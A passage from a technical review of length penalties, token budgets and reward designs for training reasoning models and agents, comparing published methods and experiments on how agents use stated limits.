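Suppose a model makes four attempts at a hard problem. The table compares a penalty of 0.0001 per token with Arora and Zanette's penalty at $\alpha = 0.2$. Both sets of advantages use GRPO's usual scaling so that they can be compared.

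| Attempt | Reward, price on all answers | Advantage | Reward, charge on correct answers | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 14,000 tokens | −0.40 | −1.42 | 0.85 | +0.90 |
| Correct, 9,000 tokens | 0.10 | +1.28 | 0.95 | +1.10 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.20 | −0.34 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.05 | +0.47 | 0 | −1.00 |

If the token penalty applies to all answers, training discourages the longer correct answer more than any other attempt and reinforces the 500-token guess. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, training reinforces both correct answers, the shorter one slightly more.

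The total token penalty must stay smaller than the reward for a correct answer, even when wrong answers are exempt. If the penalty of 0.0001 per token applied only to correct answers, the 14,000-token answer would still score −0.40, while the wrong answers would score 0. Arora and Zanette's S-shaped curve and the ceiling on *LACONIC*'s multiplier both keep the penalty below the reward.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) credits an earlier method, Short-RL, with showing that penalizing length only in correct answers can make training more stable, and calls the reason an open question. The four wrong answers in the collapse example suggest part of the reason. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, all four get a reward of 0, and the model learns nothing from them about length.

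When quality is a matter of degree, multiplying quality by a length factor works better than adding a brevity bonus. Suppose one answer has a quality of 0.9, and another has a quality of 0.6 but earns a brevity bonus of 0.4. The worse answer wins, 1.0 to 0.9. If the better answer's score is instead multiplied by 0.8 for its length, the better answer still wins, 0.72 to 0.60. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* gives this reason for using a multiplicative reward. The reward bases each request's length budget on the shorter end of the model's own good answers, and ignores length when a request has too few good answers to compare.

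These remedies again leave long failures unpenalized. If only correct answers are penalized for length, the reward does not favor abandoning a hopeless problem after 3,000 tokens over continuing to 30,000. Moonshot's reward for an older model, Kimi k1.5, was a compromise. According to Liu, Zhou and colleagues, a correct answer gained up to 0.5 for being short or lost up to 0.5 for being long, relative to the shortest and longest attempts. A wrong answer could lose reward for being long but could not gain any for being short.

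### Fixed and adaptive prices compared

Some methods adjust the length penalty during training. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method by Su and Cardie that changes the penalty's coefficient according to the model's current accuracy. It also describes how Light-R1 limits the reward for shortening to prevent an early collapse. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) varies the length penalty with the difficulty of the question. It adjusts the reward for a correct answer in proportion to how far its length is from the average correct length, so the bonuses and penalties within a group cancel out. It also adds a hard cap by giving −1 to any answer that exceeds the maximum length.

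*LACONIC* includes a direct comparison, with all methods applied to the same model, DeepScaleR:

| Training | MATH length | MATH accuracy | AIME-24 length | AIME-24 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3,019 | 85.9% | 8,140 | 38.8% |
| Arora and Zanette's charge, fixed coefficient | 1,585 | 82.0% | 6,440 | 32.7% |
| Hou and colleagues' staged caps | 1,802 | 84.2% | 4,598 | 35.0% |
| *LACONIC*, average budget of 2,000 | 1,556 | 85.6% | 3,976 | 34.8% |

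The relative charge, which has a fixed coefficient, shortened answers by 47% on MATH and by 21% on the harder AIME-24. The staged caps and the self-adjusting penalty each shortened answers by similar proportions on the two benchmarks. The relative charge therefore distinguished most between easy and hard problems, which is desirable under the theory of prices. This may be partly because it can compare lengths only when at least two attempts are correct, which happens less often on hard problems.

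It did not get better results from that separation. On MATH, the model trained with it used about as many tokens as the *LACONIC* model but was 3.6 points less accurate. This agrees with Liu, Zhou and colleagues' finding that the relative charge over-shortens answers to simple questions. The adaptive penalty did better here, but the comparison comes from *LACONIC* itself, and the methods differ in more than how they set the penalty.

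### What laboratories disclose

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes its charge in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). During training, the system prompt states an effort level $b$ between 1 and 100, and each response loses

$$\min\Big\{C_{\max},\; k(b)\,\frac{L}{L_{\text{norm}}}\Big\}, \qquad k(b) = k_0\,e^{-(b - b_{\min})/\tau}$$

The penalty grows linearly with the number of reasoning tokens $L$, up to a maximum of $C_{\max}$. $L_{\text{norm}}$ is a reference length. The coefficient $k(b)$ starts at $k_0$ for the lowest effort level and shrinks as the requested effort rises, at a rate set by $\tau$. Training compares responses only with others at the same effort level. The formula applies to correct and wrong answers alike, so the maximum keeps a long correct answer scoring above a short wrong one, provided that $C_{\max}$ is smaller than the reward for being correct. Once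 a response has lost $C_{\max}$, further tokens do not increase the penalty.

DeepSeek justifies the exponential with the rule from the earlier worked example, that the best stopping point is where the value of one more token equals the charge for it. If the value of another token decays exponentially, the best length rises linearly with effort, and it rises faster on problems where extra thinking stays useful for longer. The test results match these predictions in direction. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased average length from 4,600 tokens to 11,400 on AIME 2026, and from 29,100 to 86,100 on the much harder MathArena Apex 2025. Accuracy on Apex rose from 25.3% to 65.6%.

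The results were less consistent for coding agents. Higher effort always produced longer runs, but success rose only loosely with run length, with plateaus and dips in most tests. At a lower token price, the agents sometimes used more tokens without solving more tasks.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a linear length penalty combined with a hard cap. The effort setting controls how many tokens a rollout may use, and a rollout that runs out of tokens gets no reward for correctness. Among equally correct solutions, the penalty favors shorter ones, so training still rewards stopping early when the cap is high.

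Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* page describes a reward that favors shorter correct runs. In a correct run of $T$ steps, step $i$ earns $r\gamma^{T-i}$, where $r$ is the reward for the outcome and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. With an illustrative $\gamma$ of 0.98, the first step earns 83% of the reward in a 10-step run and 37% in a 50-step run. Failed runs get no such discount. The company's newer model seems to use a hard cap instead of a per-step discount. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning at several levels of reasoning effort, and Raschka describes a rule that gives a reward of −1 to any response over its budget.

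### Prices and quantities

Weitzman's 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities* compares two ways to regulate a firm whose costs only the firm knows. The regulator can order a quantity, or set a price and let the firm choose how much to produce. An order fixes the quantity even if it turns out to be very expensive to produce, while a price lets the firm adjust but may lead to a quantity far from what society needs. Weitzman showed that the price does better on average if the firm's marginal cost rises more steeply than the marginal benefit to society falls, and the order does better if it rises less steeply.

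The following application to training is an inference, since Weitzman was writing about economic planning. A developer knows what tokens cost but not how much each task needs. Let $v$ be the rate at which the value of another token falls as a model uses more, and $d$ the rate at which the developer's cost of another token rises. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance in the value of another token across tasks, the average advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is

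$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2\,(v - d)}{2v^2}$$

Suppose a model's chance of success initially rises at a rate of 10 percentage points per thousand tokens on an easy task and 18 on a hard one, and the rate falls by 2 points with each thousand used. Each thousand tokens costs the developer the equivalent of 6 points. The best choice is then 2,000 tokens on the easy task and 6,000 on the hard one, and a model charged 6 points per thousand would use those amounts. Under a cap of 4,000, a model that maximises success uses all 4,000 on both tasks, and the developer loses 4 points on each compared with the best choice.

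Suppose that each further thousand tokens does 3 points more harm than the last, perhaps because the agent is approaching a deadline. The harm at 4,000 tokens is still 6 points per thousand. The same charge now loses 3.6 points per task, compared with 1.6 for the cap, because it lets the model use 6,000 tokens on hard tasks when about 4,800 would be best.

For most reasoning tasks, each token costs roughly as much as the last, so the argument favors a price. It favors a cap near a deadline or near the end of a context window, which limits how much text a model can take in at once. Methods such as LASER-D and *One Policy, Any Budget* reduce the uncertainty by estimating difficulty from the share of attempts that succeed. The comparison assumes that the model responds to a price as well as Weitzman's firm would, and in the collapses described above, training failed to produce that response.

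Government budgets offer evidence about allowances that expire. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, studied purchases by US federal agencies, which generally lose money they have not committed by the end of the fiscal year. Spending in the last week was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, and IT projects bought at year's end had lower quality ratings. The Department of Justice, which could carry over some unused money for IT projects, did not show the same pattern.

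When each reasoning problem has its own cap, unused tokens also expire, because they can't be used on the next problem. The shared cap in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* works more like the Department of Justice's arrangement. In Yang and colleagues' analysis, extra reasoning that makes one answer more likely to be right does no harm under the shared cap unless it crowds out a later answer, whereas a per-token penalty applies to every added token, useful or not.

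The analogy fails because officials have reasons to use up a budget that a model under a hard cap does not. Officials want the things they buy, and may fear that an underspent budget will be cut next year. The model gets no reward for using tokens, and its next cap does not depend on how many it used. Agencies also hold money back for emergencies and rush to spend what is left at the end of the year, while a model that has already solved a problem has no such reserve to use up. An agent would face a similar incentive only if training cut its allowance after it left some unused.

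## How agents treat a stated limit without budget training

An agent that uses its whole allowance after training under a cap may have done the same before that training. Several experiments provide a baseline by giving existing models a limit and measuring how much they use, with no further training. (Companies rarely disclose how they trained these models, so the original training may have included limits too.)

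### Search agents that can't see their limit

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested agents on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take persistent web searching to answer. The agent had separate allowances for searching and for opening pages, and a run ended when the agent answered or used up either one. In the basic version, the agent doesn't know the limits. These are the results for Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro:

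| Limit per tool | Average searches | Average pages opened | Questions that reached the search limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.87 | 0.60 | – | 10.3% |
| 30 | 13.77 | 1.33 | 9.2% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 13.95 | 1.31 | 0.8% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 14.24 | 1.36 | 0% | 12.6% |

Raising the limit from 30 to 100 added about half a search per question. The agent didn't know the limit, so it was stopping on its own, and we can't infer from this how it would respond to a limit it could see.

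Liu and colleagues report that the agent often left much of its allowance unused because it wrongly thought its answer was good enough or because it was stuck. They also built a framework called BATS, which makes the same model plan its search, check each answer and start again until an allowance runs out. With 100 uses of each tool allowed, BATS averaged 87 searches and answered 24.6% of questions correctly. When it stopped at the first answer that passed the check, it got only 18.7% right, so the extra attempts helped. BATS cost about $1.10 per question, compared with $0.10 for the basic agent. It uses most of its search allowance because its program keeps restarting the model, regardless of whether the model would have stopped on its own.

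### What changes when the agent sees what remains

Liu and colleagues added a Budget Tracker that shows the agent, after each tool response, how much of its allowance it has used and how much remains. The prompt also recommends three to five searches at a time while at least 70% of the allowance remains, and one at a time when less than 30% remains. An agent that follows this advice will search more under a larger limit, so results with the tracker don't isolate the effect of showing the agent its limit.

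With a limit of 10, the tracker raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's average from 7.87 searches to 8.48, its accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%, and its cost per question from 5.2 cents to 6.8. The paper emphasises that the agent with the tracker made 40% fewer searches than the basic agent with a limit of 100, at about the same accuracy, but those two agents differed in their limits as well as in whether they had the tracker.

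Two further experiments used a single limit on all tool calls. In one, Gemini-2.5-Flash handled retail customer-service conversations. In the other, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview fixed bugs in real software projects.

| Task | Limit | Calls, limit hidden | Success, limit hidden | Calls, tracker shown | Success, tracker shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 10 | 6.29 | 47.8% | 5.38 | 55.5% |
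| Customer service | 30 | 6.59 | 59.0% | 6.66 | 61.4% |
| Customer service | 50 | 6.59 | 59.0% | 6.82 | 63.2% |
| Coding | 50 | 46.0 | 36.8% | 45.7 | 55.4% |
| Coding | 70 | 53.6 | 63.0% | 55.1 | 70.0% |

The customer-service agent came closest to restraint. With a visible limit of 50 calls and a prompt that encouraged liberal use, it made fewer than seven calls on average and succeeded more often than under the tighter limits.

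The coding agent used more than 90% of its 50 calls. Raising the limit to 70 led to more calls and many more successful fixes, so the lower limit was binding and this was productive saturation. With the limit at 50, the tracker raised success by 18.6 percentage points without adding calls, plausibly because an agent that can see the cut-off coming submits its fix in time.

### A stated limit that nobody enforces

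All of these limits eventually stop a run. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of stating a limit from that of enforcing it. The agent repaired short Python functions. At each turn, the model submitted a complete program and received the number of hidden tests passed. The main model was a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and the main limit was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

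The experiment had five conditions, each with 544 runs, four on each of 136 tasks. One condition added a neutral sentence of similar length to the prompt, as a placebo for the sentence stating the limit.

| Limit enforced | Sentence added to the prompt | Tasks solved | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| No | States the limit | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Yes | None | 53.5% | 630 |
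| Yes | Neutral | 60.7% | 602 |
| Yes | States the limit | 57.9% | 609 |

When the prompt stated a limit that wasn't enforced, the average run used six times the limit. That was 807 tokens, or 8%, less than when the prompt didn't mention a limit, but this saving may have nothing to do with the budget. The unenforced runs had a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens. With the limit stated, 416 runs solved their task and 121 hit the ceiling, compared with 400 and 136 without it. Fifteen fewer runs of 35,000 to 40,000 tokens would lower the average by roughly 1,000 tokens, which is more than the whole saving. The model seems to have saved tokens by solving a few more tasks, and there is no sign that it trimmed its work to fit the limit.

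The sixfold overrun also exaggerates how often the model broke the limit, because the runs that hit the ceiling used most of the tokens. When Nabi and colleagues silently enforced the limit, more than half of the runs still solved their task within it. A similar share of the unenforced runs probably finished within the limit without the model trying to. A model that ignores its budget can therefore have fairly high natural compliance, which Lamb and colleagues also measure in untrained baselines.

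The stated limit appears to have had no effect on the model's behavior, but the model had little opportunity to cut its usage. After a failed attempt, it was automatically prompted for another, up to ten turns in all. It could save tokens only by writing shorter programs or by repeatedly replying without code, which ended the run.

### Does it help to disclose an enforced limit?

Silently enforcing the limit cut the share of tasks solved from 73.5% to 53.5% and the number of tokens per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179. On a separate set of 18 repair tasks, a larger token allowance raised the success rate from 63% with enough tokens for one attempt to 82% with enough for four.

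Telling the model about the enforced limit raised success by 4.4 points over silent enforcement, but the neutral sentence, which described the task as part of a batch of automated evaluations, raised it by 7.2 points. Compared with that placebo, stating the limit lowered success by 2.8 points (95% confidence interval from a loss of 6.2 to a gain of 0.7), and by 4.2 points under a tighter limit of 1,000 tokens. A countdown of remaining tokens did no better than a neutral message at each turn. Token use was almost the same with the limit stated as with the placebo, so telling the model about a limit seems to have little effect on how many tokens it uses, even when the limit is enforced.

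The placebo result casts some doubt on the gains from the Budget Tracker, because Liu and colleagues compared the tracker with a prompt that lacked its additional text. Some of the smaller gains could come from the extra text alone, but that is less likely to explain the 18.6-point gain in coding.

The tracker also came with advice on how to use the allowance, which the stated token limit lacked, and an agent can count its tool calls much more easily than its tokens. The models and tasks differed too. The repair experiment used small open models on short tasks, and an agent with only two attempts has little to plan. A second model, with 4 billion parameters, solved 11% of tasks without a limit and none under any limit. These results are therefore weak evidence of how stronger agents treat a budget on long jobs.

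### Token budgets measured in dollars

Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested five models on *APEX-Accounting*, a benchmark of 160 bookkeeping tasks such as reconciling accounts and calculating accrued expenses. They set budgets of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task and converted these into token limits using each model's prices. More capable models had much larger budgets. The prompt stated the total number of tokens, and the program showed the model how many remained at each step.

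With a $50 budget, Anthropic's Claude-Fable-5 spent an average of $32.36 per run, or 65% of the budget, while Meta's Muse-Spark-1.1 spent $5.25, or about 11%. Much of this gap comes from token prices. If the conversion used to set the limits also applies to actual spending, Muse-Spark-1.1 used more tokens despite spending less, about 3.4 million compared with 2.3 million for Claude-Fable-5.

Neither average suggests that agents spend up to the limit, and the $50 limit constrained at most 16.9% of any model's runs. Claude-Fable-5's heavy spending was at least partly productive, because its score rose from 11.8% at $1 to 55.2% at $50, with a significant gain at every step. Muse-Spark-1.1 scored 47.2% at $1 and gained only 4.7 points by $50.

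Within a fixed budget, models tended to score lower on tasks where they used more tokens. Benchek and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since hard tasks take more tokens and still fail more often. High token use on a failed task is therefore weak evidence of waste. They also compared the same tasks under different budgets, which is more informative.

### Larger allowances that bought little

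When the budget rose from $10 to $50, average token use across the five models increased moderately, but three of them did not score significantly higher. The estimated gain was zero for Muse-Spark-1.1 and just over one point each for GPT-5.6-Sol and Grok-4.5. The extra tokens may have been of almost no use to these three models, though they used far fewer than the fivefold budget increase would have allowed.

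A visible limit may even improve results. In a separate test, Claude-Fable-5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro all scored slightly higher with a limit of 5 million tokens than with unlimited use. Benchek and colleagues suggest that models in unlimited runs keep exploring after they have reached their best answer, while a visible limit leads them to commit to one. If so, these models work longer than is useful when they have no limit, and telling them about a large but finite allowance makes them stop sooner.

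Gemini-2.5-Flash is a clearer case of extra searching with little gain in accuracy. In the hidden-limit search experiment, raising the limit from 30 to 100 increased its average from 22.8 searches to 29.9, while accuracy rose only from 9% to 10%. The model couldn't see the limit, so it wasn't trying to use it up. At the limit of 30, 43% of questions reached the cut-off, so the higher limit let more runs end on their own. Raising the limit from 50 to 100 added only one search to the average.

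Wasteful saturation can also occur without budget training. Zhang and colleagues observed it when they gave small models a useless search tool. Unlike Gemini-2.5-Flash, those models changed when they stopped to match a limit they knew about. An experimenter who finds this pattern after training a model under a cap therefore also needs to test the model from before that training.

An agent can also waste much of its spending without responding to the size of its allowance. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens and ten hours to build a cheap way of labelling millions of items, and let them check their remaining allowance at any time. On the task of detecting AI-written text, GPT 5.6 Sol spent $11.65 on average and scored 0.500, the score for submitting no answers. GLM 5.3 Flash spent $0.69 and scored 0.742. All the agents had the same allowance,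 so the comparison doesn't show whether a smaller one would have reduced the waste.

### Continuing with tasks that will fail

An agent can't stop at the right time if it misjudges its chances of finishing. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this judgment in five models. They recorded complete runs without a budget constraint, then replayed each run up to successive points and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible.

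In all four test environments, all five models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the tokens. Their predictions became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run.

When asked, the models sometimes recognised failure even though the original run had carried on. Lin and colleagues calculated the effect of ending each run the first time the model declared its task impossible. Depending on the model, this would save between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant had the largest saving but also the highest rate of false alarms, wrongly declaring the task impossible at 6.6% of the points tested in successful runs.

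These agents kept working on tasks they were failing, but the experiment doesn't show that agents use up whatever they are allowed, because the original runs had no budget. Over-optimism alone would be enough to keep an agent going. A developer might reduce waste without changing the limit by regularly asking the agent whether it still expects to succeed.

### Spending the user's money

Lin and colleagues distinguish an agent's internal budget, which covers its own computation, from external budgets, such as the money, time or stock its actions use. The dollar limits in *APEX-Accounting* are internal because the money pays for tokens, whereas a shopping agent's budget is external. An agent that tends to use up one kind of budget won't necessarily use up the other.

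Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ComboShoppingBench*, tested 11 agents, each with and without extended thinking, on 291 simulated shopping requests. An agent had to assemble a basket of compatible products, choose the best coupons and meet the user's budget. The requests expressed the budget in one of three ways, which a fixed random rule assigned independently of the agents:

| Budget wording | Baskets that met the budget |
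|---|---|
| At most a stated amount | 85% |
| Between two stated amounts | 87% |
| Around a stated amount | 49% |

When agents were given a target of "around" an amount, 36% of baskets cost too little and only about 15% cost too much. The accepted range was roughly 15% either side of the target (250 to 350 yuan for a target of 300, for example), based partly on a survey of 35 people. The agents could usually hit a range when given both ends, so it's unlikely that they fell short because they couldn't control the total. Li and colleagues suggest that agents often treat "around" as a maximum. The instruction to find the best coupons may also have pushed prices down.

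This is the opposite of saturation, but it isn't necessarily restraint, because a basket that costs much less than the user intended may contain worse products or too few of them. The 85% success rate under a maximum doesn't measure saturation either, because a basket passes whether it costs half the limit or all of it.

Finding a cheap basket can take more searching, so a low price doesn't mean the agent used little computation. The experiment allowed each agent up to 16 steps, and average use ranged from 2.3 to 10.3 rounds of tool calls.

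## Agents trained with limits and with penalties, compared

Most of the agents in the previous experiments had no budget training, and stating a limit often did little to change how much they used. In October 2026, Lamb and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford trained the same agent under limits and under penalties, using ten budget rewards, to compare what it learned from each.

### Two environments and four kinds of budget

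They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters in two environments. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, such as music and payment services. The agent carries out a user's request by writing short Python programs that send requests to the apps (API calls). BabyAI is a text-based grid of rooms in which the agent navigates and handles objects.

The budget covered tokens, API calls or steps in AppWorld, and turns in BabyAI. A step is one block of code, however many calls it contains. Each agent learned to manage one kind of budget, with the amount drawn at random from six values for each task. The prompt stated the total and gave advice, such as putting several independent calls into one block of code to save steps. After every turn, the program showed the agent how much remained.

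To choose the AppWorld budgets, Lamb and colleagues first trained an agent on task success alone and recorded how many steps and tokens it used. The six budgets run from the 1st to the 90th percentile of that usage, which for the larger model meant 10 to 29 steps or 896 to 3,904 tokens. They therefore range from tight, with less than almost every run of that agent used, to loose, with enough for 90% of its runs.

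The two main measures are the share of runs that solve the task within the budget and natural compliance, which is the share that finish within the budget when nothing cuts them off. Natural compliance doesn't depend on whether a run solves the task, so an agent that gives up immediately on every task scores 100%.

Before this training, the larger model solved 37% of the AppWorld tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the smaller one solved 19%. The larger model kept to its token budget in fewer than half of its runs. Training on success alone helped, but compliance with the budget stayed weak even though the agent saw the same budget messages.

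### What each reward gives for saving

As before, $c$ is the share of the budget used and $R$ is the task reward, which is 1 or 0. The table gives the reward for an episode that solves its task after using 50%, 95% or 120% of the budget.

| Reward | Formula | 50% used | 95% used | 120% used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | $R$ at the cut-off | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gate | $R \cdot \mathbf{1}[c \le 1]$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
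| Gate-Neg | $R \cdot \mathbf{1}[c \le 1] - \mathbf{1}[c > 1]$ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | $R + 1 - 2\sigma(2\max(0, c-1))$ | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Dual | $R - \tfrac{1}{2}\min(1, \max(0, c-1)) - \Lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[c > 1]$ | 1 | 1 | 0.40 to 0.90 |
| Linear-Cost | $R - \min(1, c/2)$ | 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.40 |

Trunc (truncation, as in DLER) stops the run at the limit, so the third episode never reaches its solution. Gate lets the run continue but gives it no reward if it exceeds the limit. Gate-Neg is the rule Moonshot used for Kimi K3. Sigmoid-Gate uses the S-shaped curve $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ to make the penalty grow smoothly with the size of the overrun.

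Dual combines a penalty for the size of an overrun with a penalty $\Lambda$ for overrunning at all. Each budget has its own $\Lambda$, which rises when the agent exceeds that budget in more than 5% of runs and falls otherwise. It can't go above 0.5.

Of these six rewards, only Linear-Cost, which resembles DeepSeek's penalty, is higher when an agent uses half the budget than when it uses nearly all of it. The other five differ in how they treat going over budget, but like a hard cap, they give no extra reward for using less of the budget.

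A seventh reward, Sigmoid, also penalizes use within the budget. Its formula is $R - \sigma(2(c-1))$, which gives 0.73, 0.525 and 0.40 for the same three episodes. These scores are almost identical to Linear-Cost's because the two curves have the same value and slope at the limit.

Training used a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the size of a penalty matters. Linear-Cost rewards saving, but much less than it rewards success. Using 50% of the budget instead of 95% raises a successful run's reward by 0.225, while turning a failure into a success with the same budget use raises the reward by 1.

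The penalty can also make quitting the better choice. Suppose an agent has used half its budget and would need the other half to finish. Under Linear-Cost, stopping gives a reward of −0.25. If $p$ is the chance of success, continuing gives an average reward of $p - 0.5$, so it is better than stopping only when $p$ is above 25%. Under Gate, continuing is better whenever the agent has any chance of finishing within the budget.

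Gate-Neg discourages risky attempts near the limit. Suppose one more attempt would succeed in time with probability $p$ and overrun with probability $q$. Under Gate, the attempt is worthwhile whenever $p > 0$, because overrunning earns no less than stopping without a solution. Under Gate-Neg, it is worthwhile only if $p > q$.

### Which rewards produced the most success within budget

Lamb and colleagues measured how far each reward fell short of the best one at every budget. They averaged these shortfalls over the budgets in each setting, then over eight settings, which covered the two model sizes and four kinds of budget.

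| Reward | Average shortfall (percentage points) | Budgets where it came within 2 points of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | 2.92 | 38.8% |
| Gate | 3.33 | 39.8% |
| Linear-Cost | 3.75 | 39.3% |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.82 | 36.9% |
| Sigmoid | 4.31 | 39.2% |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 26.0% |
| Trunc | 7.56 | 20.5% |

Linear-Cost came within half a point of Gate on average, so penalizing every unit from the first one reduced success little or not at all. It didn't improve the score either, but the score doesn't account for unused budget, so an agent that solves every task with half its budget scores the same as one that uses all of it.

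Dual works well, although neither of its two penalties does well alone. Used alone, the penalty for the size of the overrun had an average shortfall of 14.01 points, and the learned penalty for overrunning at all had an average shortfall of 7.46. Combining them helps when all eight runs in a group overspend. The penalty for overrunning at all is then the same for every run, so it cancels when the program subtracts the average, but the penalty for size still favors smaller overruns.

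Agents trained with Gate-Neg generally had the highest natural compliance, and Lamb and colleagues suggest that this reward made them hesitant near the limit and therefore somewhat less successful. No reward produced perfect compliance in every setting. When agents trained with Gate or Gate-Neg overspent, they usually exceeded the limit by comparatively little, although neither reward penalizes larger overruns more heavily.

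Most of these comparisons use one training run per reward and setting. When Lamb and colleagues repeated one AppWorld setting with different random seeds, three runs with only the size penalty differed by around 10 points at intermediate budgets, while three Sigmoid-Gate runs differed by a few points. Averaging over eight settings reduces this noise, but the 0.42-point gap between Gate and Linear-Cost is still too small to rank them.

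### Why Trunc did worse than Gate

Trunc and Gate assign the same scores. A run that solves the task within the budget earns 1, and any other run earns 0. The difference lies in what the agent does in training after it reaches the limit:

1. Trunc ends the run before any action that would exceed the budget. Gate lets the agent carry on, and the program tells it that nothing remains and how far over it has gone.
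2. If another run in the group succeeded within the budget, the overspending run gets a negative advantage under both rewards.
3. Under Gate, that advantage also applies to everything the agent did after the limit. Training therefore makes those late actions less likely. Under Trunc there are no late actions to learn from.

Agents trained with Trunc therefore get no practice at stopping unaided. That could lower their natural compliance, but it doesn't directly explain the 4.2-point gap between Trunc and Gate, which is in success *within* the budget. Actions before the limit get the same advantage under both rewards, so unless the gap is due to chance, Gate's extra training on later actions must have changed earlier behaviour too. This is plausible, because needless checking in step 12 probably looks much like needless checking in step 22. Trunc has the practical advantage of using no computation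 on steps beyond the limit.

*AdaTurn* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same gap in training for agents that examine images by zooming in on parts of them. The developers of an earlier agent, Mini-o3, excluded runs that hit the turn limit from its training updates, so it learned nothing from them. On the hardest questions in a visual search test, Mini-o3's accuracy fell from 48.0% with 32 turns to 26.5% with four, often because it was still requesting another look when its turns ran out.

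Liang and colleagues instead train the agent to answer when it reaches the limit. If it asks for another tool call on its last turn, the program blocks the call and sends a message that the budget has run out and a final answer is due. The reward depends on that answer. Their agent scored 48.1% with 32 turns and 39.0% with four. Some of the gain may come from using the same forced answer in testing, and the agent also trained with varying limits stated in its prompt. The method teaches an agent to answer well with what it has when it is cut off, which is a different skill from deciding to stop.

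*Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training* (2026) trains with a gradual penalty and enforces a hard limit only when the agent is in use. It argues that training with a hard limit gives abrupt learning signals at the boundary, and that the agent must work out which of many earlier choices caused the overrun. The best next action also depends on how much of the budget remains. The method gives a larger reward for solving hard tasks so that the penalty doesn't discourage work on them.

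### How spending changed with the task and the budget

Agents trained on success alone used more resources on harder tasks, but about the same amount regardless of the budget stated in the prompt. With the budget rewards, token and step use generally rose with both difficulty and the stated budget, most clearly on hard tasks. API-call use rose sharply with difficulty but changed comparatively little with the stated budget.

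The API-call result is evidence against a general habit of using everything allowed. Most of the rewards don't penalize calls within the budget, yet the agents made few extra calls when the budget was larger. If training under limits had taught them to use their full allowance, their calls should have increased with the budget.

Rising step use has a partly innocent explanation. With 10 steps, the larger model made about 1.9 API calls per step after training with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual. With 32 steps it made about 1.5 or 1.6. Spreading the same number of calls over more steps would raise step use by roughly a quarter, while the budget more than tripled. It also lets the agent see the result of one call before choosing the next. (These averages include only runs that finished within budget, so the larger budget probably includes more hard tasks.)

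The extra resource use was at least partly productive. Lamb and colleagues also counted successes without cutting runs off, and by that count agents that used more resources generally solved more tasks. They give an example of an agent, trained with Sigmoid-Gate, that stopped early. It had seven turns to open two doors in BabyAI. It planned a route of at most five turns, sent seven moves together in one turn and finished after four turns, although the reward gave no credit for the three it saved.

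A direct test of wasteful saturation would check whether resource use on easy tasks levels off under the largest budgets, where success has already levelled off. Lamb and colleagues plot average resource use by difficulty, but they do not compare how much of a loose budget Linear-Cost and Gate leave unused. That comparison would show most clearly whether penalizing resource use within the budget teaches agents to use less.

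### New budgets, harder tasks and a different benchmark

The stronger rewards kept their advantage at AppWorld budgets not used in training. For steps and API calls, these included budgets above and below the training range.

Lamb and colleagues then tested the agents with step budgets on AppWorld's test-challenge set, which has 417 harder tasks and includes unfamiliar apps. The agents trained with the stronger rewards still generally solved more tasks within budget, and stayed within budget more often, than the untrained models or those trained on success alone. The larger model's success kept rising beyond 29 steps, its largest training budget, which suggests that it could make good use of a larger budget when tasks required it.

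ASTRA, the other benchmark, has 3,116 personal-assistant scenarios involving emails, calendars, messages and contacts. The agents attempted them without further training, with budgets of 2 to 14 steps. Many of these budgets were below the training minimum of 10. Again, agents trained with the stronger budget rewards generally succeeded within budget more often and complied with their budgets better than agents trained on success alone. Success rose with the budget at first and then flattened.

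Compliance also rose with the budget, but this would happen even if an agent ignored its budget, because a larger budget is easier to stay within. The budget-trained agent's advantage over the success-only agent is better evidence that the training carried over to ASTRA. ASTRA used the same style of code and the same budget messages as AppWorld, which probably made the transfer easier.

### The missing fixed price

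Linear-Cost penalizes an agent for the share of its budget it uses, so the penalty per unit shrinks as the budget grows. With a budget of $B$, each unit adds $1/(2B)$ until the total penalty reaches 1. A step adds 0.05 with 10 steps allowed and 0.017 with 29. A larger allowance therefore gives the agent a reason to use more, even if the task and the true cost of a step are the same.

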